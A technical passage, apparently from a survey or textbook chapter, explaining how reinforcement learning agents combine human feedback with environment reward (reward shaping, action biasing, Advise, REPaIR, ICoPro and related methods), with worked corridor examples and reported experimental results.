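Potentials of this kind are hard to design. Brys and Taylor's tutorial slides, *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the designer assigns the desired action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. An agent that takes the desired action and then moves to something with potential 0 receives an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the behaviour the designer wanted to encourage.

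In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way round this, called dynamic potential-based advice. The expert supplies any reward function she likes, *R*ᵉˣᵖ, and the agent learns a potential from it. It does so by treating −*R*ᵉˣᵖ as a reward and estimating the long-run value Φ of each action under that reward, in the same way as it estimates *Q*. Once Φ has settled, and leaving chance aside, it satisfies

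$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^{\text{exp}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

Rearranging gives γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*) = *R*ᵉˣᵖ(*s*, *a*). The shaping reward has the form of a potential difference but equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at 0, the agent could ignore the leftover term and the optimal policy would not change.

That looks too good to be true, since once the agent settles, it receives the environment reward plus the raw advice, the same sum that made looping worthwhile. Behboudian and colleagues found the error. When the potential changes during learning, the term left after the cancellation is its current value, Φₜ(*s*, *a*), not its starting value of 0. An agent that leaves this term out can settle on a worse policy. The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used only good advice, such as +1 for moving right or down in a grid whose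 goal was in the bottom right corner.

Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by adding Φₜ(*s*, *a*) back each time the agent chooses an action. The correction restored the optimal policy, but good advice no longer made learning faster. The formulas would suggest this result, because the correction cancels the shaping's effect on the agent's estimates when it chooses an action.

They therefore proposed a method that gives up on the reward altogether, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns *Q* from the environment reward alone and a separate value function Φ from the advice, this time without the reversed sign. It chooses the action with the largest

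$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

where ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. Once ξ is 0, the advice has no influence left. In their experiments the agent found the optimal policy despite misleading advice and learned faster with useful advice. *Q* never contains the advice, so bad advice leaves nothing to unlearn except the consequences of having explored in the wrong places. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out the cost of the fixed schedule: the agent spends too long on bad advice and may drop good advice too early.

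### Eight combinations in Mountain Car

Ten years before PIES, Knox and Stone compared eight ways of combining a model of human ratings with an environment reward, an approach they called TAMER+RL. In each, a person first trains a TAMER agent, and the resulting model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) of her ratings then helps a second agent learn from the environment reward. The second agent used SARSA(λ), which updates its estimates much like Q-learning but values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there rather than the best one.

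The task was Mountain Car, with a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the hilltop. Knox and Stone took two models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents earlier, one from the best trainer and one from a trainer near the middle of the group. They ran each combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes, tried several strengths of human influence, and kept the best.

| Combination | What the agent does with *Ĥ* | Influence fades | Total reward over 500 episodes |
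|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | Adds weight × *Ĥ* to the reward | Yes | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| 2. Extra feature | Uses *Ĥ* as an input to its value function | No | Worse |
| 3. Head start | Starts with value estimates equal to constant × *Ĥ* | No schedule | Slightly better at times |
| 4. Q augmentation | Adds constant × *Ĥ* to its estimates, in choices and in updates | No | Better |
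| 5. Extra action | Gains an action meaning "do what *Ĥ* favours" | No | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| 6. Action biasing | Adds weight × *Ĥ* to its estimates, in choices only | Yes | Best with both models |
| 7. Control sharing | Lets *Ĥ* choose the action with probability *p* | Yes | Second best |
| 8. Potential | Uses the highest *Ĥ* in each state as a potential | No | Little effect |

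With the typical trainer's model, several combinations beat both SARSA(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone in total reward and final performance. Only action biasing and control sharing collected more total reward than the best trainer's TAMER agent. After 1,000 episodes, SARSA(λ) alone still had not reached the final performance that most of the successful combinations reached in 500.

The potential-based version failed, although it is the one backed by a theorem. Knox and Stone argue that this is because the ratings show which action is better in a given state but carry almost no information about which states are better. In the corridor, the lenient teacher's highest rating is +1 in every cell, so every cell has the same potential and the agent receives no extra reward when γ = 1. Knox and Stone add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states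 are better.

The starting values of the estimates also mattered. Every reward in the task is negative, and SARSA(λ) alone did best with optimistic estimates starting at 0, while the combinations did best with pessimistic ones starting at about −120. An optimistic agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries. Because the human model makes it try the good actions first, those soon look worse than the untried ones, and the agent switches to the bad actions. In the corridor, an agent that starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and follows the teacher's advice to go right in cell 1 then has estimates of −0.5 for right and 0 for left.

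### Why it is better to influence the choice than the reward

The 2010 results left open whether the entry point or the fading explained why some combinations did better, since the weight on human reward faded in three of the four best combinations and in none of the four worst. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four best on Mountain Car and on balancing a pole on a cart, over a range of weights. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both SARSA(λ) and the TAMER agent on every measure in both tasks. Q augmentation came next and reward shaping last. On the pole task, even the best weight for reward shaping made no significant difference. Reward shaping and action biasing had their weights faded in the same way, so fading can't explain the gap between them.

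Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects how the value estimates are updated. Q augmentation does both, and it performed in between. The evidence comes from two simple tasks and three human models, one of which an author trained, but the corridor shows why the pattern is plausible.

With the lenient teacher's ratings added to the reward at *w* = 6, looping earned 1 per round. If the agent instead leaves the reward unchanged, learns the correct values for γ = 1, and adds 6 times her rating only when it chooses an action, then in cell 3 right scores 9 + 6 = 15 and left scores 7 − 3 = 4. The agent goes right, as it does in every other cell. Her leniency does no harm because only the ranking of the actions matters at each choice, and her ratings do not accumulate from one step to the next.

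A wrong ranking still does harm for a while. The teacher who is wrong about cell 4 rates right −1 and left +1 there. With *w* = 6, right scores 10 − 6 = 4 and left scores 8 + 6 = 14, so the agent turns back just before the goal. If the weight shrinks by 2% per episode, it takes about 89 episodes to fall below 1, after which the agent's own values determine its choice. Until then, the agent reaches the goal only through random exploration, but it records the +10 correctly when it does. If the designers instead add the same ratings to the reward, the +10 becomes 4, and the step back from cell 4 appears to earn 5 instead of −1. Those errors enter the estimates for earlier cells and remain for some time after the weight has faded.

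Control sharing also avoids corrupt estimates, but it is cruder. The human model either picks the action, even when the agent's own estimates are clearly higher for another one, or has no effect on the choice. Because of this, control sharing earned somewhat less total reward than action biasing in the 2010 experiment, though the two ended at about the same level.

### Training while the agent learns

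In those experiments, the person had finished training before the second agent began. The 2012 study also let a trainer step in at any time. A weight that shrinks with each episode doesn't work in that setting, because it might already be close to zero when the trainer arrives, or still be large in parts of the task she has never seen.

Knox and Stone's solution was to let the influence depend on where she has trained recently. The agent keeps a trace between 0 and 1 for each feature of the task, such as a region of positions and speeds. While she is training, the trace of an active feature rises by up to 0.2 per step. When she isn't, all traces decay. The weight on her model at any moment is

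$$\beta = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where *fᵢ* is how active feature *i* is, *eᵢ* is its trace, and *c* is the largest weight allowed. If each corridor cell were one feature, five steps of training in cell 3 would raise its trace to 1. The agent would then give her model the full weight *c* in cell 3 and none in a cell she had never visited with it.

One of the researchers trained the agent, starting either from the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of the pole task. Agents using action biasing or control sharing earned more reward than SARSA(λ) in all conditions, but three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance. Even in the weakest case, control sharing with late training on the pole task, the agent earned almost twice as much as SARSA(λ).

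Starting human training early gave a higher total reward, but agents that first learned alone made better use of the training. When Knox and Stone counted episodes from the moment training began, the agents trained later did better in three of four comparisons and equally well in the fourth, even though they had fewer episodes of training.

In live training, the trainer reacts to what she sees, which creates a difficulty that doesn't arise with a finished model. Under control sharing, the agent switches abruptly between two policies, so good and bad moves follow each other within moments and she may find it hard to rate any one of them.

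### Advise: feedback as evidence about the best action

Action biasing still converts a label such as "good" into a number that has to suit the scale of the environment reward. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues removed that conversion with Advise, an algorithm that treats each label as evidence about whether the action is optimal. Advise is the original form of policy shaping and the source of the earlier formula for how much to believe a teacher of consistency *C*.

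The earlier formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an action has received *g* "goods" and *b* "bads". If the action is optimal, each "good" has probability *C* and each "bad" has probability 1 − *C*, so the labels together have probability *C*ᵍ(1 − *C*)ᵇ. If it isn't optimal, they have probability (1 − *C*)ᵍ*C*ᵇ. With even prior odds, the probability that the action is optimal is the first of these divided by their sum. Dividing the numerator and denominator by *C*ᵇ(1 − *C*)ᵇ gives an expression in which *g* and *b* appear only as the difference Δ = *g* − *b*.

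For *C* = 0.8, a lead of one "good" gives 0.80, a lead of two gives 0.94 and a lead of three gives 0.98. If the teacher has only one best action in mind for each state, a "bad" for one action also counts in favour of the others. The weight for action *a* is then

$$\pi_F(a) \propto C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}$$

In a corridor cell where right has two more "goods" than "bads" and left has one "bad", right gets a probability of 98%, the same as if right had three more "goods" than "bads" and left had no feedback.

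The agent also has an opinion of its own. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each value estimate instead of a single number. By drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often each action has the highest value, the agent obtains a probability π_R(*a*) that the action is best according to the environment reward. Advise multiplies the two opinions and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

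$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_R(a)\,\pi_F(a)$$

Suppose the agent's own experience in a cell gives right a probability of 30% and left 70%, while one "good" from a teacher with *C* = 0.8 gives right 80% and left 20%. Multiplying the probabilities for each action gives 0.24 for right and 0.14 for left, so right gets 63% after normalizing. If the agent had much more experience and gave right only 1%, the same "good" would raise it to just 4%. No schedule is needed to reduce the teacher's influence, because a fixed amount of feedback matters less as the agent becomes more certain from its own experience.

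Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other methods on a 5 × 5 Pac-Man board with two food pellets and one ghost, and on a 4 × 4 Frogger board with two cars and two water hazards. A simulated teacher commented on a share *L* of the actions and was right with probability *C*. The researchers measured the total reward over 300 episodes, averaged over 500 runs. In the table, 0 means the method did no better than the agent without a teacher, and 1 is the highest possible total. Each cell gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

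| Method | Ideal: *L* = 1, *C* = 1 | Inconsistent: *L* = 1, *C* = 0.55 | Infrequent: *L* = 0.1, *C* = 1 | Moderate: *L* = 0.5, *C* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

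(The heading of the published table swaps the values of *L* and *C* for the two middle cases. The text and the learning curves agree on the assignment given here.)

Advise performed best in six of the eight tests. Its advantage was clearest with the inconsistent teacher, whose feedback was barely more accurate than chance. Advise gave her feedback little weight, while control sharing relied on it and did very badly in Pac-Man.

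The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it was given the correct value of *C* and the other methods do not use it. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods' settings for the ideal teacher and kept them for the other three teachers, and they acknowledge that different settings might have done better. Their follow-up test supports this. With moderate feedback in Pac-Man, action biasing learned faster than the baseline when each comment was worth 1,000 points. With the inconsistent teacher, the same value severely harmed learning, and the best value was zero. The right number of points therefore depends on the teacher's consistency, and a designer who knows *C* still has to find that number by trial.

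The size of the task also matters. On a 6 × 6 Frogger board with four cars and 33,360 states, feedback was nearly useless to the competing methods at their old settings, because its influence faded before the agent had learned the larger task. Advise still helped without any adjustment.

Overestimating *C* can do less harm than underestimating it. With a true *C* of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made Advise about as slow as learning without a teacher. An estimate of 1 made it faster in these two games. But with an estimate of 1, a single unopposed "bad" gives an action a probability of zero, and Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating *C* can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

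The more serious weakness is systematic error. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise corrupts it, and their simulated teacher fit this assumption. (Where several actions were equally good, they subtracted 10 points from the environment reward of all but one, so that only one was optimal.) The teacher who is wrong about cell 4 doesn't fit it. After she has said "bad" to the final step five times, an agent that assumes *C* = 0.8 would need to be 99.9% sure from its own experience just to make the two directions equally likely, and each further "bad" raises that threshold. The agent can hardly gain that experience if it almost never takes the step. Advise has no fading weight, so it lacks the protection provided by Knox and Stone's rule that human influence must recede.

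### Shaping in deep reinforcement learning

Designers still add human reward to environment reward. For example, a 2025 system rewarded a robot arm when a viewer's brain signals showed no sign of an error. In a 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and examines whether the earlier guarantees still hold in such systems. The shaping theorem covers a fixed potential, but human feedback and the models trained on it change during learning.

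Shaping rewards may fail to cancel when an agent learns from a replay buffer, the store of past steps from which most deep learners train. If the potential has changed since the agent stored a shaping reward, the old and new potentials no longer cancel along a path. Clipping can also prevent cancellation. Many agents for Atari games clip every reward to between −1 and +1. In the corridor, with a potential of −5 per step from the goal and γ = 1, a step right earns −1 + 5 = 4 and a step left earns −1 − 5 = −6, so a loop of one step each way totals −2. After clipping, the two rewards are +1 and −1, so the loop totals 0 and the agent is no longer penalised for the wasted steps. Recomputing the shaping reward from the current potential avoids the first problem, and leaving rewards unclipped avoids the second. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still unresolved how fast a shaping reward may change before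 it destabilises the learner.

### Feedback that only directs exploration

A designer can go further than action biasing and limit the person's influence to the collection of experience. Schiavi and colleagues do this in CueLearner, where a network trained on directional hints replaces the person. For example, when the robot selects a direction to walk, the network corrects it, then takes the corrected direction as input and corrects it again, until the corrections become small or a limit on their number is reached. The robot walks in the final direction and stores what happened, including the environment reward.

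This works best with an off-policy learner, which can learn about the best policy from steps chosen by another policy. Q-learning is off-policy because it values the next state by the best action available there. SARSA values the next state by the action taken next, so if a bad adviser kept turning the agent back at cell 4, the agent would learn a low value for that cell. A Q-learning agent with the same experience would undervalue cell 4 only until it had tried the final step a few times. If CueLearner's hints were wrong at cell 4, the guided episodes would never reach the goal, but the unguided episodes in between still could.

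Schiavi and colleagues tested this on simulated billiards and on a four-legged robot that received 10 points for reaching a goal, −10 for a collision and nothing otherwise. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints reduced the training needed by about a third. The walking robot learned almost nothing without guidance and succeeded with 350 to 500 hints. With demonstrations, it needed only 50 to 100 labels, probably because walking towards the goal is a good enough strategy to copy. A hand-written rule for walking towards the goal helped about as much. For the final test, the researchers gave 500 hints themselves in under 40 minutes, trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot in an obstacle course, where the robot had only minor scrapes.

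The same paper also uses hints to adjust a finished policy without further learning from reward, which shows what the environment reward contributes. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 hints raised it to 82%. They then moved the robot to a very different building, where it succeeded 68% of the time. When the hint network could change the robot's direction by any amount, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A path planner with the same freedom reached 93% success, so the problem was what the network had learned from the hints. During training, the agent would have received −10 for each collision these corrections caused and would have learned to avoid them, but here the robot carried out the corrections without learning from the collisions.

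## Using the environment reward to find the human's mistakes

An environment reward lets an agent judge its teacher by the outcomes of following the teacher's guidance, which an agent that learns only from human rewards cannot do. For example, if a robot is penalised for colliding while it follows a person's hint, the penalty is evidence that the hint was bad.

Most methods in the previous section don't use the reward in this way. Action biasing and control sharing reduce the teacher's influence over time, whether her feedback was good or bad, and Advise uses one consistency *C* for every state. If a teacher is wrong only near a robot arm's joint limits, these methods give her feedback either too much weight there or too little everywhere else.

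### Scoring feedback by the final total

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe the problem as an Imperfect Feedback Markov decision process, which has seven parts:

$$(S, A, T, R, F^*, F, \gamma)$$

*T* is the transition function, and *F* is the teacher's feedback. *F*\* is the correct feedback, which rates actions more highly the more the optimal policy for *R* favours them. As before, a corruption function Γ turns *F*\* into *F*. The reward *R* has to be correct, but it can be sparse, with a positive reward at the goal, a penalty for states to avoid and perhaps a small penalty per step. *F*\* would give the agent the same information in a more useful form, because it covers every step.

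To recover *F*\*, the agent would have to reverse Γ. It can't do this directly, since it would know the correct feedback only after learning the true values, and by then it would no longer need a teacher. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), estimates the reversal from the totals of whole episodes:

1. During an episode, the agent records each state, action and piece of feedback, and adds up the environment reward.
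2. When the episode ends, the agent checks every combination of state, action and feedback that occurred in it. If the total is the highest so far for that combination, the agent stores it as *R*ₘₐₓ(*s*, *a*, *f*).
3. It converts the stored total into a trust between 0 and 1. For praise, the trust is

$$t = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a,f) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}$$

   where the minimum and maximum cover all stored totals. For blame, the trust is 1 minus this fraction.
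4. If the trust is at or above an upper threshold, the agent keeps the feedback. If it is at or below a lower threshold, the agent inverts the feedback. Between the thresholds, it discards the feedback.

REPaIR then passes the revised feedback to an ordinary method such as action biasing or policy shaping. It uses the total reward rather than the immediate reward because a step towards a distant goal often brings a negative immediate reward.

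In the corridor, suppose the stored totals range from −10, for a step that has so far occurred only in failed episodes, to 7. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85, REPaIR treats feedback on a step as follows:

| Best total of any episode with this step | Trust in "good" | Trust in "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1: keep | 0: invert |
| 5 | 0.88: keep | 0.12: discard |
| 1 | 0.65: discard | 0.35: discard |
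| −10 | 0: invert | 1: keep |

The teacher who is wrong about cell 4 labels the step into the goal "bad". Every successful episode ends with that step, so the step's stored total is always the highest in the table. After the first success, her "bad" has a trust of 0 and REPaIR changes it to "good". But the agent has to reach the goal once first, and her "bad" makes that less likely. Until then, every total is −10, so the formula divides zero by zero.

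### A bad step in a good episode

The same teacher also praises the step left from cell 4. An agent that takes this step once and then recovers reaches the goal on step 6 and earns 5, so her mistaken praise has a trust of 0.88 and REPaIR keeps it. With action biasing this does little harm, because both directions from cell 4 are now labelled "good" and the agent uses its own values to choose between them. But if a competent teacher labels the step left "bad", that correct label has a trust of only 0.12 and the agent discards it.

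The corridor is small enough that the problem eventually disappears. Once every step has occurred in an episode with at most one wasted move, the lowest stored total is 5 and the scale runs from 5 to 7. Praise for stepping left from cell 4 then has a trust of 0. In a large task, some steps will probably still have occurred only in failures, so the scale stays wide and one wasted move hardly lowers an episode's position on it.

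Stored totals never fall, so a reckless action that once succeeded by luck keeps the credit for that success. REPaIR can also turn correct praise into blame if a good action has occurred only in episodes that a later mistake ruined. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues justify the rule by saying that an action should not be catastrophic if it was part of one of the best episodes so far. This is a reasonable way to identify disastrous actions, but a weak way to distinguish good actions from mediocre ones.

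### Results in simulation and on a robot

In Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' simulation, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and then end the task. It received +100 for ending with the correct numbers, −10 for ending with the wrong ones and −1 for any other action. The simulated critic described earlier gave correct feedback in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of states. The researchers averaged the results of 30 trials of 100 episodes at each accuracy level.

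They added REPaIR to three methods (control sharing, action biasing and policy shaping), always with a trust parameter of 0.8. They compared each combination with the same method alone, run at ten trust settings. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of those settings that REPaIR significantly beat on total reward, and the number after it is the percentage that REPaIR significantly lost to.

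| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 | 50 / 40 |
| 20% | 70 / 20 | 70 / 10 | 60 / 0 |
| 40% | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 50 / 30 |
| 80% | 0 / 40 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 20 |
| 100% | 30 / 50 | 10 / 60 | 60 / 30 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR matched or improved performance at five of the six levels of feedback correctness for control sharing and action biasing, and at all six for policy shaping. However, with control sharing at 60% and 80% correct feedback, REPaIR beat none of the ten settings and lost to four. The gains were clearest when most of the feedback was wrong, but in that case a designer would do better not to use the teacher at all. Agents with REPaIR outperformed Q-learning without feedback when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or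 at least 80% for control sharing.

When all the feedback was correct, action biasing with REPaIR did worse than six of the ten settings, and control sharing with REPaIR did worse than five. Because the critic's quality isn't known in advance, REPaIR discards some of the correct feedback, while a method that treats all feedback as correct can use all of it.

REPaIR also needs a lower and an upper threshold, which the researchers chose separately for each method: 0.05 and 0.85 for control sharing, 0 and 0.95 for action biasing, and 0.05 and 0.35 for policy shaping. With an upper threshold of 0.35, an action whose best total is in the middle of the scale keeps the teacher's label. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say that the thresholds depend on the task and the learning method but not on how often the feedback is wrong, so designers don't have to guess the teacher's accuracy to set them.

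In the robot test, a camera system took the place of the human teacher. An arm learned to grasp a cup by moving over a 4 × 4 grid, and the gripper's sensors showed whether it had succeeded. The camera system praised moves towards the cup and blamed the others. Its feedback could be wrong when the arm blocked its view, which happened completely in 25% of positions and partly in another 12.5%. Over 40 episodes, policy shaping with REPaIR earned an average total of 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with *C* = 0.8 and 1,027 with *C* = 0.2. Each was run only five times, and the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). The test shows that the method runs on a real robot when feedback errors depend on the state, but gives little evidence that it helps.

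REPaIR learns a separate trust for every combination of state, action and feedback, so it can't transfer what it learns about one state to a similar one. This is a handicap with human teachers because, as Kessler Faulkner noted in a talk called *Robots Learning from Real People*, people often can't give much input.

### Inconsistency and hesitation as warning signs

An agent can look for other signs of a mistake besides the outcome. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, combine three signs in a method called LUNAA. Their teachers name the next action instead of judging the last one, and the agent calculates its trust in that advice from:

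- consistency, based on the last ten pieces of advice in the same state. If a share *q* of them named this action, the score is (*q* − 0.5)/0.5, or 0 if *q* is below a half;
- hindsight, which scores the advice by the best episode total seen with it, as REPaIR does for praise;
- behavioural cues, namely how long the person took to answer and how much her face moved.

Trust is the lowest of the three scores. If the teacher named the same action in eight of her last ten answers, the consistency score is 0.6. With a hindsight score of 0.88 and a cue score of 0.9, trust is 0.6, so the agent rejects the advice at least 40% of the time. The agent also becomes more likely to reject advice as it grows more confident in its own policy.

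In a small simulated grid, advice was correct everywhere except in one state. When the wrong advice there varied, an agent that used consistency and hindsight together learned faster than one that trusted its own policy more over time, and faster than one without advice. When the teacher always gave the same wrong advice, the two indicators were no better than the simpler method, and both methods learned more slowly than an agent without a teacher. Adding simulated behavioural cues solved this problem, but only because the simulated teacher usually looked uncertain when wrong. The benefit disappeared when half of the wrong advice looked confident.

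Scherf and colleagues then asked 28 people to advise a robot that sorted objects by weight. In one task, the participants saw objects and boxes with matching colours, but the correct box did not depend on colour. Their advice about going to an object and grasping it was mostly right, but they often chose the wrong box. The researchers replayed this advice to learning agents, and those using consistency and hindsight learned significantly faster than those using either comparison method.

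The participants' false belief may have been unusually easy to detect. The robot's description of the state included weight but not colour, so a person who consistently sorted by colour would have appeared to give conflicting advice in the same state. If the robot had recorded colour too, the same person would have looked consistent.

Response times could help identify when participants were unsure, but not when they were confident and wrong. In another task, participants took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object, compared with 1.17 for a familiar one. But in the colour task, before participants learned whether their choices were correct, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (1.60 seconds compared with 1.81). Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers excluded seven bearded participants because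 the software couldn't read their faces reliably.

### Teachers who stop paying attention

A teacher who looks away may give wrong feedback in a state where she was right a minute earlier. A table that records trust by state and action doesn't distinguish the two occasions. According to Scherf and colleagues, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) addressed inattentive teachers and argued that an agent should learn to distinguish patterns of error instead of trusting all feedback equally.

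One way to follow a teacher's attention is to treat her current reliability as something hidden that the agent has to infer. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, do this for action advice. Their agent considers several possible values of λ, which plays the same role as β in the choice rule for preferences. The probability that the adviser suggests action σ in state *s* is proportional to

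$$e^{\lambda Q(s,\sigma)}$$

In cell 3 of the corridor, right has a value of 9 and left a value of 7, so an adviser with λ = 1 suggests left only 12% of the time. If the agent initially assigns 50% probability to λ = 0 (she is guessing) and 50% to λ = 1, a suggestion of left raises the probability that she is guessing to 81%.

The agent can also assume that her reliability changes with a small probability on each step. If that probability is 5% and she makes no further suggestion, the 81% falls to 78% on the next step and keeps falling towards 50%. A teacher who was distracted can therefore regain the agent's trust, but a reliable teacher gradually loses some of that trust when she is silent.

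Asmar and Kochenderfer tested simulated advisers in two tasks where the agent couldn't see everything relevant. In one, a rover had to decide which rocks were worth collecting. The average rewards for one version were:

| Agent | Poor adviser, λ = 1 | Good adviser, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Follows every suggestion | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns λ | 23.6 | 27.8 |

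Learning λ barely hurt performance with a good adviser, and it made even a poor adviser useful. Allowing for a 5% chance that λ changes at each step lowered the result only from 23.6 to 23.3. But the advisers followed exactly the rule the agent assumed, and the values of λ the agent considered included the true one. The rule also excludes advisers who prefer the wrong action, and gives each adviser the same λ in every state at any one time. Asmar and Kochenderfer first solve the task without advice to obtain the *Q* values, so their agent needs a model of the environment as well as its reward.

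They also give the agent an action for requesting advice, with a penalty for each request or a limit on the number. This avoids tiring the human adviser and may also avoid some harmful advice. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning much worse in a simple environment without threats. In a block-stacking task, an agent that asked for advice where it was most uncertain learned better than one without advice.

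The value of advice also depends on how certain the agent takes it to be. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), an agent without advice earned a total reward of 698. Advice from a program on 20% of states raised this to about 9,900 with no uncertainty attached, but lowered it to 524 when the researchers set the uncertainty to 0.8. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) uses trained networks as advisers and sets the frequency and accuracy of their advice in advance, rather than trying to infer the advisers' quality.

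### Language models that flag biased feedback

A language model can check human feedback for mistakes before the agent has seen any outcome. *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Nazir and Banerjee, 2025) presents LLM-HFBF, a method in which a language model looks for bias in human feedback and corrects it. The system then adds the corrected feedback to the environment reward. In simulated motorway driving, biased feedback reduced the average reward per episode by nearly 94% compared with unbiased feedback, while the methods using a language model performed about as well as unbiased feedback.

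The "human" feedback came from coded rules with a balanced, aggressive or reckless driving style. Nazir and Banerjee say that even minor biases can badly damage learning, but the biases in their rules were large. The balanced rules gave +2 for a safe path and +1 for braking before a possible collision, while the aggressive and reckless rules gave −2 for each. A language model may fairly easily recognise that punishing a driver for braking is wrong. The test doesn't show whether it could find a subtle mistake in a task it knows little about.

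The language model also relies on general knowledge rather than the environment reward, so it acts more like another teacher than like REPaIR. If it shares a person's misconception, it will approve her mistake. Nazir and Banerjee acknowledge that language models have biases too, but argue that these tend to be systematic and so may be easier to audit.

*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) deals with a language model's errors by turning its rankings into a potential for reward shaping, so inconsistent rankings produce uninformative rewards. In the corridor, if the model ranked cell 4 above cell 3 only half the time, the two cells would get about the same potential, and a step between them would earn almost no extra reward. If the model consistently ranked them the wrong way round, the agent would learn more slowly, but the optimal policy would stay the same, because the shaping theorem holds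 for any fixed potential.

### When the environment reward is also wrong

REPaIR treats the environment reward as correct. If the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, scoring people against it can remove the judgements that would have corrected it. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, a player might want the agent to rescue divers, although the training reward doesn't properly credit rescues. If she praised a rescue that led to a lower score, REPaIR could discard her praise or turn it into blame.

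Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, allow both signals to be wrong. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

1. The agent acts and records the proxy rewards. A person watches short pieces of this behaviour and may name a better action for a state, or say nothing if every action was good.
2. The agent adjusts its value estimates until it mostly agrees with all the corrections collected so far.
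3. It trains on the proxy rewards as in ordinary Q-learning, while continuing to train on the corrections. For states without a correction, it uses the preferred action of an earlier copy of itself as a substitute label, which stabilises learning and reduces the number of human labels needed.

The corrections enter through a margin loss. If the person recommends action *a*ᴸ in state *s*, the loss is

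$$\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a^L,a)\right] - Q(s,a^L)$$

where ℓ is 0 for the recommended action and a positive margin for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the recommended action's value exceeds all others by at least the margin.

Suppose the person wrongly recommends left in cell 4, where the values under the proxy reward are 10 for right and 8 for left. With a margin of 1, the loss is 11 − 8 = 3. Training on this loss raises the value of left and lowers that of right, while training on the proxy reward moves both back toward their original values. In a simplified version, with the two targets fixed, a squared error for each value and a weight *w* on the margin loss, the estimates settle at 10 − *w*/2 for right and 8 + *w*/2 for left as long as *w* is below 3. Left has the higher estimate if *w* is above 2. If the designer divided all the rewards by ten, left would have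 the higher estimate at any weight above 0.2. The preferred action therefore depends on the weight and the scale of the rewards, and neither is evidence of whether the person or the proxy reward is right.

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on simulated driving and Atari games, with corrections for at most 1% of the agent's steps. The labeller was a trained agent that was not always optimal. The table gives average scores in four games with the larger of two label budgets. The "corrections only" column shows ICoPro without the third phase.

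| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,067 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |

ICoPro beat both single-signal versions in all four games and outscored its labeller in Seaquest. In Alien, however, simply imitating the full set of corrections after training worked equally well. ICoPro's performance held up when less than a quarter of the corrections were random, and it could do significantly better than the labeller when half of them were.

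In the Atari tests, the simulated labellers had learned from the same kind of reward that ICoPro used as its proxy. The labels and the proxy therefore favoured much the same behaviour, and the labeller was mainly further along in learning it. The driving tests are better evidence about conflicting goals, because the reward the labeller had learned from differed from most of the proxies.

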